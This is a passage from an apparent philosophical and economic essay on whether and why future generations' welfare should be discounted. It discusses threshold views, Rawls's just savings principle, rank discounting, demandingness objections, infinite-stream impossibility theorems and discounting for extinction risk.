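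The strong view faces a different objection. If needs always come first, a society would have to forgo enormous gains for people just above the threshold to secure a trivial gain for someone just below it. Timmer (2024), in *Intergenerational Justice and Freedom from Deprivation*, accepts this objection but thinks the weak view has the opposite fault. If a unit of welfare has a moral value of 100 for a deprived person and 1 for an affluent person, then giving one unit to each of 101 affluent people outweighs giving one unit to one deprived person.

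Timmer's solution uses two thresholds. People below the deprivation threshold lack basic necessities, and people above the affluence threshold live very well, though their lives could still improve. Freeing people from deprivation in one generation always takes priority over providing affluence in another. In every other case, large enough benefits can outweigh it. He illustrates the view with a deprivation threshold of 10, an affluence threshold of 100 and three possible distributions.

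| Distribution | One person in one generation | Each of billions of people in another |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 9 | 10,000 |
| C | 10 | 100 |

Timmer prefers B to A because in B billions of people rise from the edge of deprivation to affluence, while one person loses one unit. He prefers C to B because moving from B to C frees one person from deprivation, and the billions lose only welfare above the affluence threshold. The second preference is harder to accept, because each of the billions gives up 9,900 units so that one person can gain one. Timmer thinks that anyone who gives significant weight to freedom from deprivation should accept this loss. But he also insists that gains above the affluence threshold matter to justice, so he cannot dismiss the loss as trivial.

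His rules can also give inconsistent results when applied to more than two generations. Suppose that a unit of welfare has a value of 100 for deprived people, 10 for people between the thresholds and 1 for affluent people, except where Timmer's absolute priority applies. One policy takes a unit from a deprived person today and gives a unit to each of 11 people in 2126 who live between the thresholds. The gain is worth 110 and the loss 100, so this is an improvement. A second policy takes the unit back from each of those 11 people and gives one to each of 111 affluent people in 2226. The gain is worth 111 and the loss 110, so this is an improvement too. Together, the two policies take a unit from a deprived person to benefit affluent people, which the absolute priority forbids.

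Unless Timmer gives everyone below the affluence threshold absolute priority over everyone above it, he has to accept that a series of improvements can make things worse. That is awkward for a principle that successive generations are supposed to follow one step at a time. But he rejects absolute priority because it would sacrifice huge gains to the affluent for a minor gain to someone who was almost affluent already.

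Even if Timmer can repair his rules, they do not help the needs argument much. He holds that what happens to people between his two thresholds matters to justice, so their welfare should not be ignored or discounted just because their basic needs are met. A discount could begin only once people are affluent, and even then his view gives no reason to weigh their welfare by when they live.

### What the present may do once it has met its duties

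On one reading of the needs argument, the present generation may favour itself once future people's basic needs are met, just as people who have paid their debts may spend the rest of their money as they like. Benefits to comfortable people in 2226 may be as valuable as benefits to comfortable people now, but on this reading the present generation has no duty to provide them.

The economist Talbot Page proposed a two-step view of this kind, though his was not about needs. *Intergenerational Justice as Opportunity* (Page 1982) gives the example of someone who borrows a friend's house for a month. Before leaving, the guest restocks the refrigerator, mows the lawn and generally puts things back as they were. Leaving flowers would be a gift, not a requirement. Page thought that justice similarly required each generation to keep the resource base "essentially intact", and that discounting could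 keep its traditional role once people had met the constraints of justice.

Keeping resources intact and meeting needs are different duties. A generation that used up all the easily mined copper but left its successors rich and well fed might satisfy Meyer and Pölzler, though probably not Page. If a generation inherited good soil and widespread hunger and passed on both, it might satisfy Page but not Meyer and Pölzler. Anyone who uses Page's second step to support the needs argument therefore has to defend a different first step.

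It is also doubtful that the traditional role requires a positive δ. Page illustrates the usual case for discounting with a choice between two ways to spend $100,000. A short-term safety programme would save two lives this year, and a safer nuclear plant would save four lives in thirty years. At a discount rate of 7 percent, the four later lives are worth about half a life now, so the short-term programme is the better choice. The economist can point to a plan better for both generations than the safer plant. Half the money goes to the short-term programme now, saving one life, and the other half is invested at 7 percent. After thirty years the investment grows to $381,000, enough to save slightly more than seven lives if the same programme is still available at the same price.

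This is a good plan if somebody keeps the fund for thirty years and then spends it on safety. But a person who counts every life equally, whenever it is saved, would also choose it over the safer plant, because it saves eight lives instead of four. So the example, like Nordhaus's appeal to opportunity cost, does not support a positive δ.

Once a generation has done its duty to meet later people's basic needs, the two-step view only permits it to make the future still better. It could ignore the further welfare of people in 2226, discount it at 3 percent or count it in full without injustice. This permission does not help an official choose between a δ of 0.5 percent and one of 3 percent. It also does not explain why the weight should keep falling over time. If the present generation has secured the needs of people in 2226 and people in 2526, neither group has a remaining claim, so the later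 group's claim cannot be weaker.

Meyer and Roser's theory supports the needs argument better than Page's does. They accept that the priority view may hold among contemporaries but prefer a threshold between generations. A low-paid worker in Leeds who has enough might then still have a claim on her richer neighbours, while a worker in the same position in 2226 would have no claim on those neighbours. That gives a government a reason of justice to put the worker in Leeds first. Their case rests partly on a worry that the number of future people would overburden people living now, and that worry would need its own argument. Even if they are right, the difference amounts to a single drop in weight between people who share a society and people who do not, rather than a yearly rate.

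Their account of harm produces a similar drop. People who would exist with or without a policy can complain if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been, even if they remain comfortable. People who owe their existence to the policy can complain only if it leaves them below the threshold. A child already at school can therefore complain on either ground, while somebody born in 2226 may be able to complain only about being left below the threshold.

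Not everyone thinks it matters whether the people a policy affects would have existed without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes Parfit's example of two medical programmes, one of which a government must cancel. One programme tests pregnant women so that doctors can prevent a disability in the child. The other tests women before they conceive, so that they can wait and have a different, healthy child. On Parfit's "no-difference view", the programmes are equally worthwhile, even though only the cancellation of pregnancy testing would make any particular child worse off. A person who agrees with him should also think that it makes no difference whether comfortable people would have existed without the policy that affects them.

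Permission to discount once basic needs are met can also allow too much. Timmer reports an objection by the philosopher Axel Gosseries that, if justice is concerned only with deprivation, people may run down what they have inherited and leave their successors with just enough. Suppose the needs threshold is 10 and people today live at 30. They could run down their forests, savings and universities until their successors lived at 10, and nobody would have a complaint. Very few people would accept this. The obvious remedy is to add a duty to leave later people at least as much as the present generation inherited. Later people would then have claims well above their basic needs, and the present generation could discount only gains beyond what it inherited.

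### When the duty to save ends

Rawls developed the best-known theory in which a duty to the future ends. His just savings principle requires people to save for their successors until they have securely established just institutions. The threshold is therefore a society's ability to maintain fair laws and basic liberties, not the welfare of each person in it. Rawls calls the period before this point the accumulation stage. In the steady state that follows, justice no longer requires people to make their successors richer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, they must still do what is needed to preserve just institutions, and Rawls adds that they should leave their descendants at least the equivalent of what they received.

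Rawls derives the principle from the same imagined choice that he used against discounting, in which people do not know which generation they belong to. Because they all belong to the same generation, they would otherwise have little reason to save, since nothing they agreed to could change whether earlier generations had saved for them. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls dealt with this problem by assuming that they care about their descendants. He later replaced this assumption with a requirement that they choose a principle they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Since they might belong to a poor early generation or to a later one, they will agree to some saving but not to unlimited saving.

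Rawls rejected time preference, so he did not treat the end of accumulation as the point when discounting begins. He recognised that utilitarianism could demand heavy sacrifices from poorer generations for much richer ones, and that discounting would partly correct this. *Justifying social discounting* (Zuber and Asheim, 2011) quotes his view that discounting still "has no intrinsic ethical appeal". He preferred a different theory of what each generation owes, rather than a utilitarian sum with a correction added.

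His principle can also conflict with a positive δ. A planner who maximises discounted welfare chooses the growth rate g at which the return on capital equals δ + ηg. Take a society in the steady state, with a δ of 3 percent and an η of 1. If capital returns 5 percent, the planner wants consumption to grow by 2 percent a year, which would make people more than seven times as rich after a century. Rawls doesn't require this growth. If capital returns only 2 percent, the planner wants consumption to shrink by 1 percent a year, to 37 percent of its starting level after a century. Rawls forbids this, because people would be running down capital and leaving their descendants less than they had received.

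Ramsey's 1928 paper contains another way for saving to end. Ramsey assumed that there is a highest level of welfare that people can attain, either because more goods would no longer make them better off or because more capital would no longer produce more goods. He called this level Bliss. In the part of the paper where he did not discount, he asked how much a nation should save in order to keep the total shortfall from Bliss, added up over all future time, as small as possible. His answer was

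saving × marginal utility of consumption = Bliss − current welfare.

The left side is the welfare that people give up this year by saving. The right side is how far they are from the best attainable life. When they reach Bliss the right side is zero and saving stops, although Ramsey has given every generation's welfare the same weight throughout. (If people can only approach Bliss without ever reaching it, saving may never stop.)

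Bliss is a much higher standard than basic needs. Saving stops at Bliss because nobody can gain anything more, but a family with clean water, enough food and a good clinic can still gain a great deal. A supporter of the needs argument has to explain why people today may give those gains less weight. Ramsey offers no explanation, while Rawls thinks the point of saving is to make just institutions possible, not to maximise welfare. But his explanation limits how much people must save, and he applies the same limit to every generation.

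### Rules that discount those who are better off

Discounting is attractive because it spares a poor generation from saving for richer ones, and some economists have tried to keep this benefit without giving anybody less weight for living later. *Sustainability and discounted utilitarianism in models of economic growth* (Asheim and Mitra, 2008) proposes a rule called sustainable discounted utilitarianism, which compares each generation with those that come after it. If the earlier generation is worse off, the rule discounts later welfare in the usual way. If the earlier generation is better off, the rule gives its interests no weight.

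Zuber and Asheim go further and propose rank-discounted utilitarianism. It ranks generations from worst off to best off, regardless of when they live. The worst-off generation receives a weight of 1, the next β, the one after that β², and so on, where β is between 0 and 1.

Suppose three generations have welfare levels of 10, 20 and 30, and β is 1/2, so the weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Ordinary discounting assigns the weights by date, and rank discounting assigns them by welfare.

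| Generation | Welfare | Weight by date | Weight by rank | Weighted welfare under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 20 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 10 |
| Third | 30 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 7.5 |
| Total | 60 | | | 27.5 |

Both methods give 27.5 because welfare rises over time, so the earliest generation is also the worst off. If the first generation saved one unit so that the third could gain three, the plain total would rise from 60 to 62, but the weighted total would fall to 27.25. The sacrifice is therefore not worthwhile under either method, whether the first generation gets the most weight because it comes first or because it is worst off. Asheim and Mitra's rule also gives the same result as ordinary discounting here, since each generation is worse off than those after it.

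The two rules give different totals when the first two generations exchange welfare levels, so that the sequence is 20, 10, 30. Discounting by date now gives 20 + 5 + 7.5 = 32.5, while discounting by rank still gives 27.5 because the three welfare levels are the same. Zuber and Asheim can therefore say that their discount treats all generations alike and expresses only a dislike of inequality. Anyone who defends δ on the grounds that later people will be better off should prefer their rule, because it gives the same result if that prediction is correct and does not penalise later people if it is wrong.

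Neither rule justifies the needs argument, however, because neither refers to needs. If the needs threshold is 10 and three generations live at 7, 8 and 9, all of them are deprived, but rank discounting still gives the third generation only a quarter of the weight of the first. It assigns the same three weights if they live at 110, 120 and 130, although none of them lacks anything essential, because it gives more weight to the worse off at any level of welfare.

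Ranking generations can give very different weights to ones that are almost equally well off. If three generations have welfare levels of 10, 10.01 and 10.02, an extra unit for the first counts four times as much as an extra unit for the third. Zuber and Asheim can reply that many economists use the Gini measure of inequality, which also relies on ranks. A more serious difficulty is that a generation's weight depends on how many others fare worse, even if its own welfare stays the same. A generation at 30 has a weight of 1/4 if two generations fare worse and 1/512 if nine do. If welfare kept rising for many generations, rank discounting would therefore give the distant future as little weight as ordinary discounting does.

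In an endless future, some generations would have no weight. If the first generation has a welfare of 1 and every later generation has 0, infinitely many generations rank below the first, so a small gain for it makes no difference to the total. Zuber and Asheim acknowledge this insensitivity, and also that their rule can lead a society to change its plans as time passes, though this is not a problem in the two growth models they examine. Asheim and Mitra's rule can also give no weight to the present. If people today live at 21 and everybody after them at 20, the rule counts it as an improvement to take almost a whole unit from the present to give one later generation a thousandth of a unit.

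How much either rule discounts depends on whether future people are expected to be better off than people today. Zuber and Asheim note that if they will be, in spite of climate change, a society that cares more about inequality should discount more, which brings it closer to Nordhaus's gradual policy than to Stern's immediate action. In *Climate policy under sustainable discounted utilitarianism*, Dietz and Asheim tested this forecast with DICE, Nordhaus's model of the climate and economy, and found that without new policy, future people might be worse off than people today. When they allowed for that risk, the amount worth paying to reduce emissions was sometimes significantly higher under the sustainable rule than under ordinary discounting, and stringent cuts increased social welfare even at a fairly high δ.

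## Whether equal weight demands too much of the present

If later people count as much as people alive today, there may be no limit to what people today should give up for them. Nordhaus raised this objection to Stern with an imaginary "wrinkle" in the climate, which would lower consumption very slightly from 2200 onwards unless people acted now. By his calculation, Stern's figures would justify cutting consumption per person from $10,000 to $4,400 for a year so that people two centuries later could go on consuming $130,000 a year instead of $129,870. In *Discounting, Climate Change, and the Ecological Fallacy*, Rendall (2019) treats the case as an example of what Parfit called the argument from excessive sacrifice.

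In *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, the economist Kenneth Arrow (1995) put the objection more starkly. He imagined a world that lives on a constant supply of perishable goods, where only the first generation can invest. Each unit it gives up provides a small extra amount for every later generation. Without time preference, the gains to infinitely many generations outweigh the finite loss to the first, so the first generation should always give up more, short of giving up everything.

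### How much to save

Arrow's world is peculiar, but a simple growth model gives similar results. Suppose a society's only resource is a stock of capital K, which includes skills and natural resources as well as machines. This capital yields an income of rK a year, where r is now the return on capital. If people save a share s of their income, capital grows by srK a year, a rate of sr. Consumption is the rest of income, so it grows at the same rate, and g = sr.

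On the best path, saving one more unit makes things neither better nor worse. The unit earns r, and the value of extra consumption falls at the rate δ + ηg, so the two must be equal: r = δ + ηg. Putting sr in place of g gives

s = (r − δ)/(ηr).

With a return of 4 percent, people should save the following shares of their income.

| | η = 1 | η = 1.5 | η = 2 | η = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1% | 97.5% | 65% | 49% | 33% |
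| δ = 1% | 75% | 50% | 38% | 25% |
| δ = 3% | 25% | 17% | 13% | 8% |

Stern's values, a δ of 0.1 percent and an η of 1, produce the 97.5 percent saving rate. People would live on a fortieth of their income while capital grew by 3.9 percent a year, and consumption would take about 95 years to reach the level they could have had from the start by saving nothing. An η of 1 allows this because a 1 percent loss to one person is then offset by a 1 percent gain to anyone else, however rich.

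Raising δ, the rate of pure time preference, tenfold to 1 percent still leaves a saving share of 75 percent. Doubling η, which measures aversion to inequality in consumption, cuts the share to 49 percent even with δ near zero. Dasgupta concludes that η is the one to raise. If the objection is that poor generations sacrifice for rich ones, the natural remedy is to give more weight to the inequality between them.

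Raising δ to 2.05 percent while keeping η at 1 would also lower the saving demanded of the present generation to 49 percent. But a δ of 2.05 percent caps the value of the whole future at 49 years of present welfare, while a δ of 0.1 percent caps it at 1,000 years. If later people are poorer, a higher η gives them more weight, whereas a higher δ gives them less.

A high η also has awkward consequences, because it applies to people alive today. Dasgupta compares a person who consumes $360 a year with one who consumes $36,000. If η is 2, a 1 percent loss to the poor person is as bad as a 50 percent loss to the rich one. If η is 3, the equivalent loss is 93 percent. Few people would accept that, though Dasgupta replies that the comparison leaves out incentives, which affect everyone's judgement about income transfers. He favours values between 2 and 4 and cites an estimate in that range from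 American consumers. Arrow cites a survey of estimates that puts η at 1.5 or less. The median economist in the survey by Drupp and his colleagues chose an η of 1 and a δ of 0.5 percent, which together imply saving 87.5 percent. The discounting that economists recommend would therefore do little to reduce the saving required of the present.

The model may exaggerate the burden. Stern complained that it was very artificial. Dasgupta agreed, but answered that nobody can see what each parameter does in a large computer model. The 97.5 percent saving rate depends on the assumption that capital earns 4 percent however much of it there is. The model also assumes that nothing else contributes to output. In the usual textbook model, output also depends on labour, returns fall as capital accumulates, and technology makes later people richer whether or not anyone saves. Once growth has settled down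 in that model, the best saving share with a δ of zero and an η of 1 equals capital's share of income. That is about a third if capital means buildings and machines, and perhaps two-thirds if it includes skills. In the broad sense, saving also includes much of what people spend on schools and clinics, so a figure near one half is less alarming than it looks. Equal weight probably does require more saving than people do now.

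### Arrow's way out

When δ is zero, the formula reduces to 1/η, whatever the return on capital. Ramsey derived this result in 1928 and admitted that the saving it required was "greatly in excess of that which anyone would normally suggest". If η is 1.5 or less, the share of income saved is at least two-thirds, which Arrow called "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". He thought it reasonable in itself to treat all generations alike, but he was more confident that no generation has to save that much. So he accepted a positive δ and very tentatively suggested about 1 percent.

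A δ of 1 percent does not solve his problem, because with an η of 1.5 and a return of 4 percent, people would still have to save half their income. δ would have to be 2.5 percent to bring saving down to a quarter.

Arrow also gave a moral reason for departing from equal treatment. Following the philosopher Samuel Scheffler, he held that people have an impartial obligation to everyone but need not meet it fully, because they also have a claim to live their own lives. Each generation may then give later generations' welfare less weight than its own. It has no reason to distinguish between later generations, so they all get the same reduced weight.

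In Arrow's argument, each generation gives all later generations the same reduced weight, rather than a weight that falls every year. He gets from this to a yearly discount rate by pointing out that no generation controls what its successors save. Each decides how much capital to pass on, expecting the next to favour itself too, a situation Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak had analysed as a game in 1968. Under Arrow's assumptions, the generations save roughly as they would if they all discounted at a constant rate.

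The constant rate in Arrow's account thus describes what generations will save, not how much any of them cares about the future. A long future can be worth far more to these generations than that rate suggests, as it can to people who give all strangers the same low weight. Dasgupta also objects that permission to favour oneself belongs in private life, and that public officials should not be self-indulgent on behalf of their contemporaries. Even if Arrow is right about officials, his argument does not justify using δ to value a catastrophe.

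### A limit on sacrifice

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that people who object to excessive sacrifice should state their actual belief, which is that no generation has to give up more than a certain amount for its successors. That belief concerns the size of the sacrifice and gives no reason to care less about a benefit because it comes later. If there is such a limit, a government should apply it directly and still count later people in full within it.

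The difference shows up when two projects cost the same. Suppose £1 billion could prevent either 1,000 deaths in 20 years or 100,000 deaths in 300 years. At a δ of 2 percent, the nearer deaths count as about 670 and the later ones as about 250, so the government prevents the nearer deaths. As a result, 99,000 more people die, and nobody alive today is spared any sacrifice, because the government would have spent the same amount on either project.

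Discounting does not guarantee a limit on what the present must sacrifice. Rendall changes Nordhaus's example so that by 2200 people have been shrunk to five inches tall and the Earth can support far more of them. At Nordhaus's preferred rate of 4 percent, $130 in 200 years is worth about five cents today. If the population grows to a little over 100,000 times its present size, five cents per person is enough in total to justify the original sacrifice, even if each person gets the $130 only once. People who object to giving up half their income to make their descendants slightly richer would presumably still object if they learned how many descendants there would be.

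Rendall therefore looks for a permission to refuse sacrifices that holds however many people would benefit. He imagines that Britain's National Health Service could either spare a patient, Bill, a year of severe pain or treat the day-long migraines of ten million people. The service decides to treat the migraines, but a computer error gives Bill the treatment. Rendall thinks Bill may keep quiet, because the other patients will be much better off than he is either way. If the alternative were to save ten million lives, Bill would have to report the mistake. On this view, people may refuse outright to make great sacrifices for those who will be much better off anyway, but they may give their own interests only limited extra weight against those of anyone else.

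He applies the same test to generations. In his example, a volcano will erupt in 2200 and permanently reduce everyone from the present American standard of living to that of Haiti, unless people now and in all later generations accept the American standard of 1985. Rendall thinks they clearly should. His test is a better account of the limit than a fixed percentage of income, which would allow a generation that had reached its percentage to let the volcano erupt to save one more dollar. But the test does not specify how large a difference counts as "much better off", and Nordhaus's case is easier than most because consumption differs thirteenfold.

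In *Discounting and the Argument from Demandingness*, Rendall also disputes the premise that equal weight would demand so much. He doubts that ordinary investment pays off for many centuries, and asks whether people today would be significantly better off if the Greeks or Romans had invested more. His doubt is reasonable, since a pound invested at 4 percent in the year 26 would have grown to about 10³⁴ pounds by 2026, and no investment has ever grown like that. He also argues that a duty to invest nearly everything would apply to every later generation too, so everyone would be poor forever, which no plausible theory could require.

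The second argument works against saving everything, but not against saving a great deal. If every generation saved 65 percent at a return of 4 percent, consumption would grow by 2.6 percent a year, and later generations would be very comfortable. As a last defence, Rendall grants that, in theory, impoverishing the present for small benefits to the future rich could have the best outcome. But he thinks that any moral code that required this would have terrible results, and that people will do more good over the long run by making sure each generation has a decent standard of living.

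### Generations without end

Some arguments for discounting depend on the future being infinite. The economist Tjalling Koopmans gave an example he called the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge. In it, a town has a fund that grows by 4 percent a year and can be spent on only one festival. Waiting another year makes the festival bigger, and without a discount its date doesn't affect its value. It is therefore always better to wait another year, but if the town waits forever, nobody gets a festival. The saving model has the same problem when δ is zero and η is 1, because people should then save everything and never consume.

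Rendall (2018), in *Discounting and the Paradox of the Indefinitely Postponed Splurge*, denies that people could get trapped in endless saving. He thinks the problem is that people who cannot foresee the end of the world cannot work out how much to save. He considers discounting a defensible response, but only alongside a rule against risking catastrophe.

A deeper problem arises in comparing endless futures. Suppose each generation's welfare is either 1 or 0, and consider two streams.

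- A: 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, …
- B: 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, …

B is better than A for the second generation and worse for no other, so anyone who counts every such improvement as better must prefer B. But both streams contain infinitely many ones and infinitely many zeros, so rearranging the generations can turn A into B. If it doesn't matter which generation gets which level of welfare, A and B are equally good.

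Allowing only rearrangements of finitely many generations avoids the contradiction, because no such rearrangement turns A into B. But Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that even this weaker kind of equal treatment conflicts with the requirement that every improvement make a stream better, if the ranking must also be continuous. Continuity means, roughly, that streams which differ by a tiny amount for every generation cannot differ sharply in value.

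To see why, suppose the generations' welfare levels in a stream include every fraction from 0 to 1. Raising one generation from 0 to 1 improves the stream. Now suppose instead that this generation rises to 1 while the generation at 1 falls to 0.99, the one at 0.99 falls to 0.98, and so on until the one at 0.01 falls to 0. This only rearranges the levels of 101 generations, so the result is exactly as good as the original stream. Yet no generation's level differs by more than 0.01 between this stream and the improved one. Smaller steps can make the difference as small as anyone likes, so continuity requires the improved stream to be no better than the original.

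Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra showed in 2003 that a numerical measure of welfare remains impossible even without continuity. No function can assign a number to every infinite stream, treat generations equally, even in the weaker sense, and give a higher number to every improvement. Their proof attaches a pair of streams to each number between 0 and 1, with one stream slightly better than the other. They choose the streams so that the pair for a larger number must always score higher than the pair for a smaller one. The stretches of the number line between the two scores in each pair therefore never overlap. Every stretch contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least as many fractions as numbers between 0 and 1. This is impossible, because the fractions can be counted off one by one and the numbers between 0 and 1 cannot.

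The theorem rules out only rankings that can be expressed as a numerical score. Lars-Gunnar Svensson had shown in 1980 that complete rankings can meet both conditions, though later work established that nobody can write one down explicitly. Both impossibility results also assume that the future is certain to contain infinitely many generations, and that the ranking must cover every conceivable stream. If the number of generations is finite, adding up their welfare treats them equally and registers every improvement. Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2018) show in *Should We Discount the Welfare of Future Generations?* that an undiscounted sum also works when the end is uncertain, provided that the expected number of people who will ever live is finite and there are upper and lower bounds on how well a life can go. The chance of extinction can make that expected number finite. They report that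 Diamond himself does not think his line of work should decide whether to discount the welfare of future generations.

The infinite case justifies very little discounting, even for someone who takes it seriously. Koopmans showed that a ranking with certain attractive properties must involve some impatience, but Dasgupta's reply to the worry about infinite totals also applies here, since a tiny δ is enough. With a δ of 0.001 percent and an η of 1, the saving model would still have people save 99.98 percent of their income. The logical problem therefore doesn't support rates of 1 or 3 percent, and solving it doesn't remove the problem of excessive sacrifice.

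### When the useful spending runs out

In the saving model, people today must save so much because there is always another investment that pays 4 percent. By contrast, spending on measures against a catastrophe, such as stockpiling vaccines, tracking asteroids or inspecting laboratories, achieves less and less after a government has paid for the best ones.

Suppose that spending this year could reduce the risk of extinction by at most one percentage point, that each 0.5 percent of national income spent removes half of the removable risk that remains, and that giving up 1 percent of income lowers the year's welfare by 1 percent. If the future is worth a million years of present welfare, the government should spend about 10 percent of this year's income. If a δ of 0.1 percent limits the future's value to 1,000 years of present welfare, it should spend about 5 percent, and if a δ of 3 percent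 limits that value to 33 years, just under 3 percent. These figures are invented, but they show how falling returns can limit the sacrifice, which varies by a factor of less than four even though the value of the future varies by a factor of 30,000.

The demands on the present would keep growing if there were always another project with a tiny chance of success. If the future is worth a million years of income, giving up 1 percent of one year's income is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by one in 100 million. Nobody can measure an effect that small, and people with something to sell could easily claim it. A limit on sacrifice would be useful, as would considerable scepticism about the estimates.

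Actual proposals have asked for far less than the saving model implies. Stern's values imply saving 97.5 percent in that model, but his review recommended spending, by Dasgupta's account, about 2 percent of rich countries' income a year. The economist Thomas Schelling remarked that if measures against climate change cost 2 percent of world income, people would become twice as rich in 2062 instead of 2060. Arrow remained convinced by the argument about saving, but according to Chichilnisky and colleagues, he wrote in 2007 that the case for limiting carbon dioxide was strong enough not to depend on the value of δ.

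The present generation need not bear the whole cost. Rendall has suggested passing some of it on to later generations by borrowing or by diverting money from other investment. If a country moves 2 percent of its income from building roads to preventing pandemics, people today consume as much as before, and their descendants inherit fewer roads but face a smaller chance of disaster. This is fair if the descendants will be richer, which they probably will be unless there is a catastrophe.

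Future people will probably be richer, but that does not justify ignoring the cases in which they are not. In another of Rendall's examples, we can either treat Bill or give ten million healthy people a chocolate each. The chocolates contain a vaccine against a virus that has a 1 in 100 chance of mutating and killing them all. On average those people are much better off than Bill, so he might think he can keep quiet. But if he does, an expected 100,000 of them will die, and the dead will not be better off than he is. Rendall argues that Bill may disregard the pleasure of the chocolates but not the deaths. The same reasoning applies to people whom a catastrophe would kill or leave destitute, but not obviously to people who would never be born after an extinction, since they would not be worse off than anybody.

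A government that spends a thousandth of national income on preventing catastrophes is far below any plausible limit on what present people can be asked to sacrifice. Until its spending approaches that limit, the worry that equal weight demands too much is no reason to discount the welfare of the future people it could save.

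## Whether the chance of extinction is a reason to discount

Most defenders of equal weight accept one reason for a positive δ, which is that future people may never exist. Sidgwick allowed for this possibility, and Stern, who rejected pure time preference, used a δ of 0.1 percent because of it. Suppose a flood barrier would prevent misery in 2226, but humanity has a one in five chance of going extinct before then. The expected benefit is four-fifths of what it would be if survival were certain, however much anyone cares about the people of 2226.

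### From a yearly hazard to a discount rate

Suppose humanity has the same probability h of ending in every year it reaches. It survives one year with probability 1 − h, two years with probability (1 − h)², and t years with probability (1 − h)^t, which is very close to e^(−ht) when h is small. If welfare in year t would be u_t, and a world without people has a welfare of zero, then expected welfare in that year is

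e^(−ht) × u_t.

Discounting welfare at a δ equal to h gives the same expression. Stern's δ of 0.1 percent a year implies that humanity survives a century with probability e^(−0.1), or 0.905, which leaves a 9.5 percent chance of extinction.

Other estimates vary widely. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (2016), in *The importance of global extinction in climate change policy*, puts the rate at 0.01 percent a year or less. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose figures appear in Thorstad's *High risk, low reward*, gives a one in six chance of existential catastrophe this century, but only one in 10,000 from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes. His one in six includes disasters that people survive, such as a permanent loss of control. The table converts these estimates into yearly rates, assuming Ord's stay constant from century to century, and adds two values of δ that economists have used.

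| Source of the rate | Chance of the end within a century | Yearly hazard | Value of the future, in years of present welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, natural causes only | 0.01% | 0.0001% | 1,000,000 |
| Ng's upper limit | 1% | 0.01% | 10,000 |
| Stern | 9.5% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Ord, all causes | 17% | 0.18% | 550 |
| A δ of 1% | 63% | 1% | 100 |
| A δ of 3% | 95% | 3% | 33 |

Anyone who justifies a δ of 1 percent by the chance of extinction alone must believe that humanity will more likely than not go extinct within a century.

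All these figures are guesses, but history puts some limit on them. Our species has existed for roughly 300,000 years. If it had faced a hazard of 0.1 percent a year throughout, its chance of lasting this long would have been e^(−300), which is effectively zero. The hazard must have been far lower for most of that time, so nearly all of Stern's 0.1 percent has to come from dangers that people have recently created. (People can only ever observe that they have survived, which weakens this evidence somewhat.)

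Extinction discounting and pure time preference lead to the same formula, but for different reasons. Ng (2002), in *Intertemporal Impartial Welfare Maximization*, points out that survival probabilities work like discount factors but are compatible with treating all generations impartially. If people became certain that humanity would last until 2226, they would no longer discount that year's welfare for extinction, but their pure time preference would not change. A constant pure time preference, applied to the past, also gives Shakespeare's welfare more weight than a living person's. The chance of extinction does not, because nobody doubts that he existed.

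### An equal chance of being anyone

Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern showed that discounting for the chance of extinction follows from treating everyone equally. They start from a thought experiment by the economists William Vickrey and John Harsanyi, in which an impartial judge chooses the policy she would want if she had an equal chance of being any of the people it affects. If there are ten people, she has a one in ten chance of being each of them, so she chooses the policy that gives the highest total welfare, with everyone weighted equally. If the generations never end, she cannot have an equal chance of being each person, because the chances must add up to one. Chances of zero would add up to zero, and equal positive chances, however small, would add up to infinity.

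Their solution is to make the chances equal only on the condition that a person's generation comes into existence. Write σ_t for the probability that humanity survives to time t, and n_t for the number of people in the generation born then. The judge's chance of being any particular one of them is νσ_t, where ν is the same for every generation. Her chances have to add up to one, so

ν × (σ₁n₁ + σ₂n₂ + σ₃n₃ + …) = 1.

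The sum in brackets is the expected number of people who will ever live. If it is finite, some ν solves the equation, and the judge maximises the sum of each person's welfare multiplied by σ_t.

The result requires the expected number of people to be finite, so the chance of survival must fall fast enough. With a constant hazard of 0.1 percent a year, a population that grew by 0.2 percent a year for ever would violate this condition. The result also requires limits to how well and how badly a life can go, and it assigns zero welfare to a person who never exists. Finally, it assumes that nobody can affect the hazard. The intended hazards are asteroids, supervolcanoes and gamma-ray bursts. If Ord is right about natural causes, a δ that covered only such events would be about a thousandth of Stern's.

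Extinction discounting also avoids the changes of plan that were a problem for the kinship view. If humanity reaches 2126, people then will raise their estimates of the chances of reaching 2176 and 2226 by the same factor. Unless they learn something new about the hazard, the relative weight of those two years stays the same, and they have no reason to abandon an earlier plan.

### When the value of extinction cancels out

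Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, extends this reasoning to other events. Suppose a government uses a simplified model to compare two climate policies. Mintz-Woo thinks the government may discount for an event if it comes from outside the model, so that it is equally likely under either policy, and if the choice of policy makes no difference to what follows the event.

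The simplest case shows why this works. Let p be the probability of the event, u the value of what follows it, and w₁ and w₂ the values of the two policies if it does not happen. Then

V₁ = pu + (1 − p)w₁

V₂ = pu + (1 − p)w₂

V₁ − V₂ = (1 − p)(w₁ − w₂).

The term pu is in both totals, so it cancels. The government can multiply the difference between the policies by 1 − p without deciding how bad the event would be. Broome would prefer to list every possible outcome with its own probability and value, but Mintz-Woo replies that this would force modellers to put a value on human extinction, which is difficult at best.

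Besides extinction, he counts the chance that people leave Earth for other planets, and the chance that they stay but live in a way that climate policy cannot affect, perhaps under domes. He tentatively gives each of these two outcomes a probability of 1 percent by 2100, which raises his δ from Stern's 0.1 percent to 0.12 percent. A plague unrelated to the climate would not count, because it would do more damage if the chosen policy had led to a larger population.

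The cancellation fails when a policy changes p. Suppose the first policy lowers the probability of extinction by ε, and the two are otherwise equally good, with w₁ and w₂ both equal to w. The difference between them is then

V₁ − V₂ = ε(w − u).

The government now has to know how much worse extinction would be than survival, which it could ignore in the earlier calculation.

### Redecorating and clearing the brush

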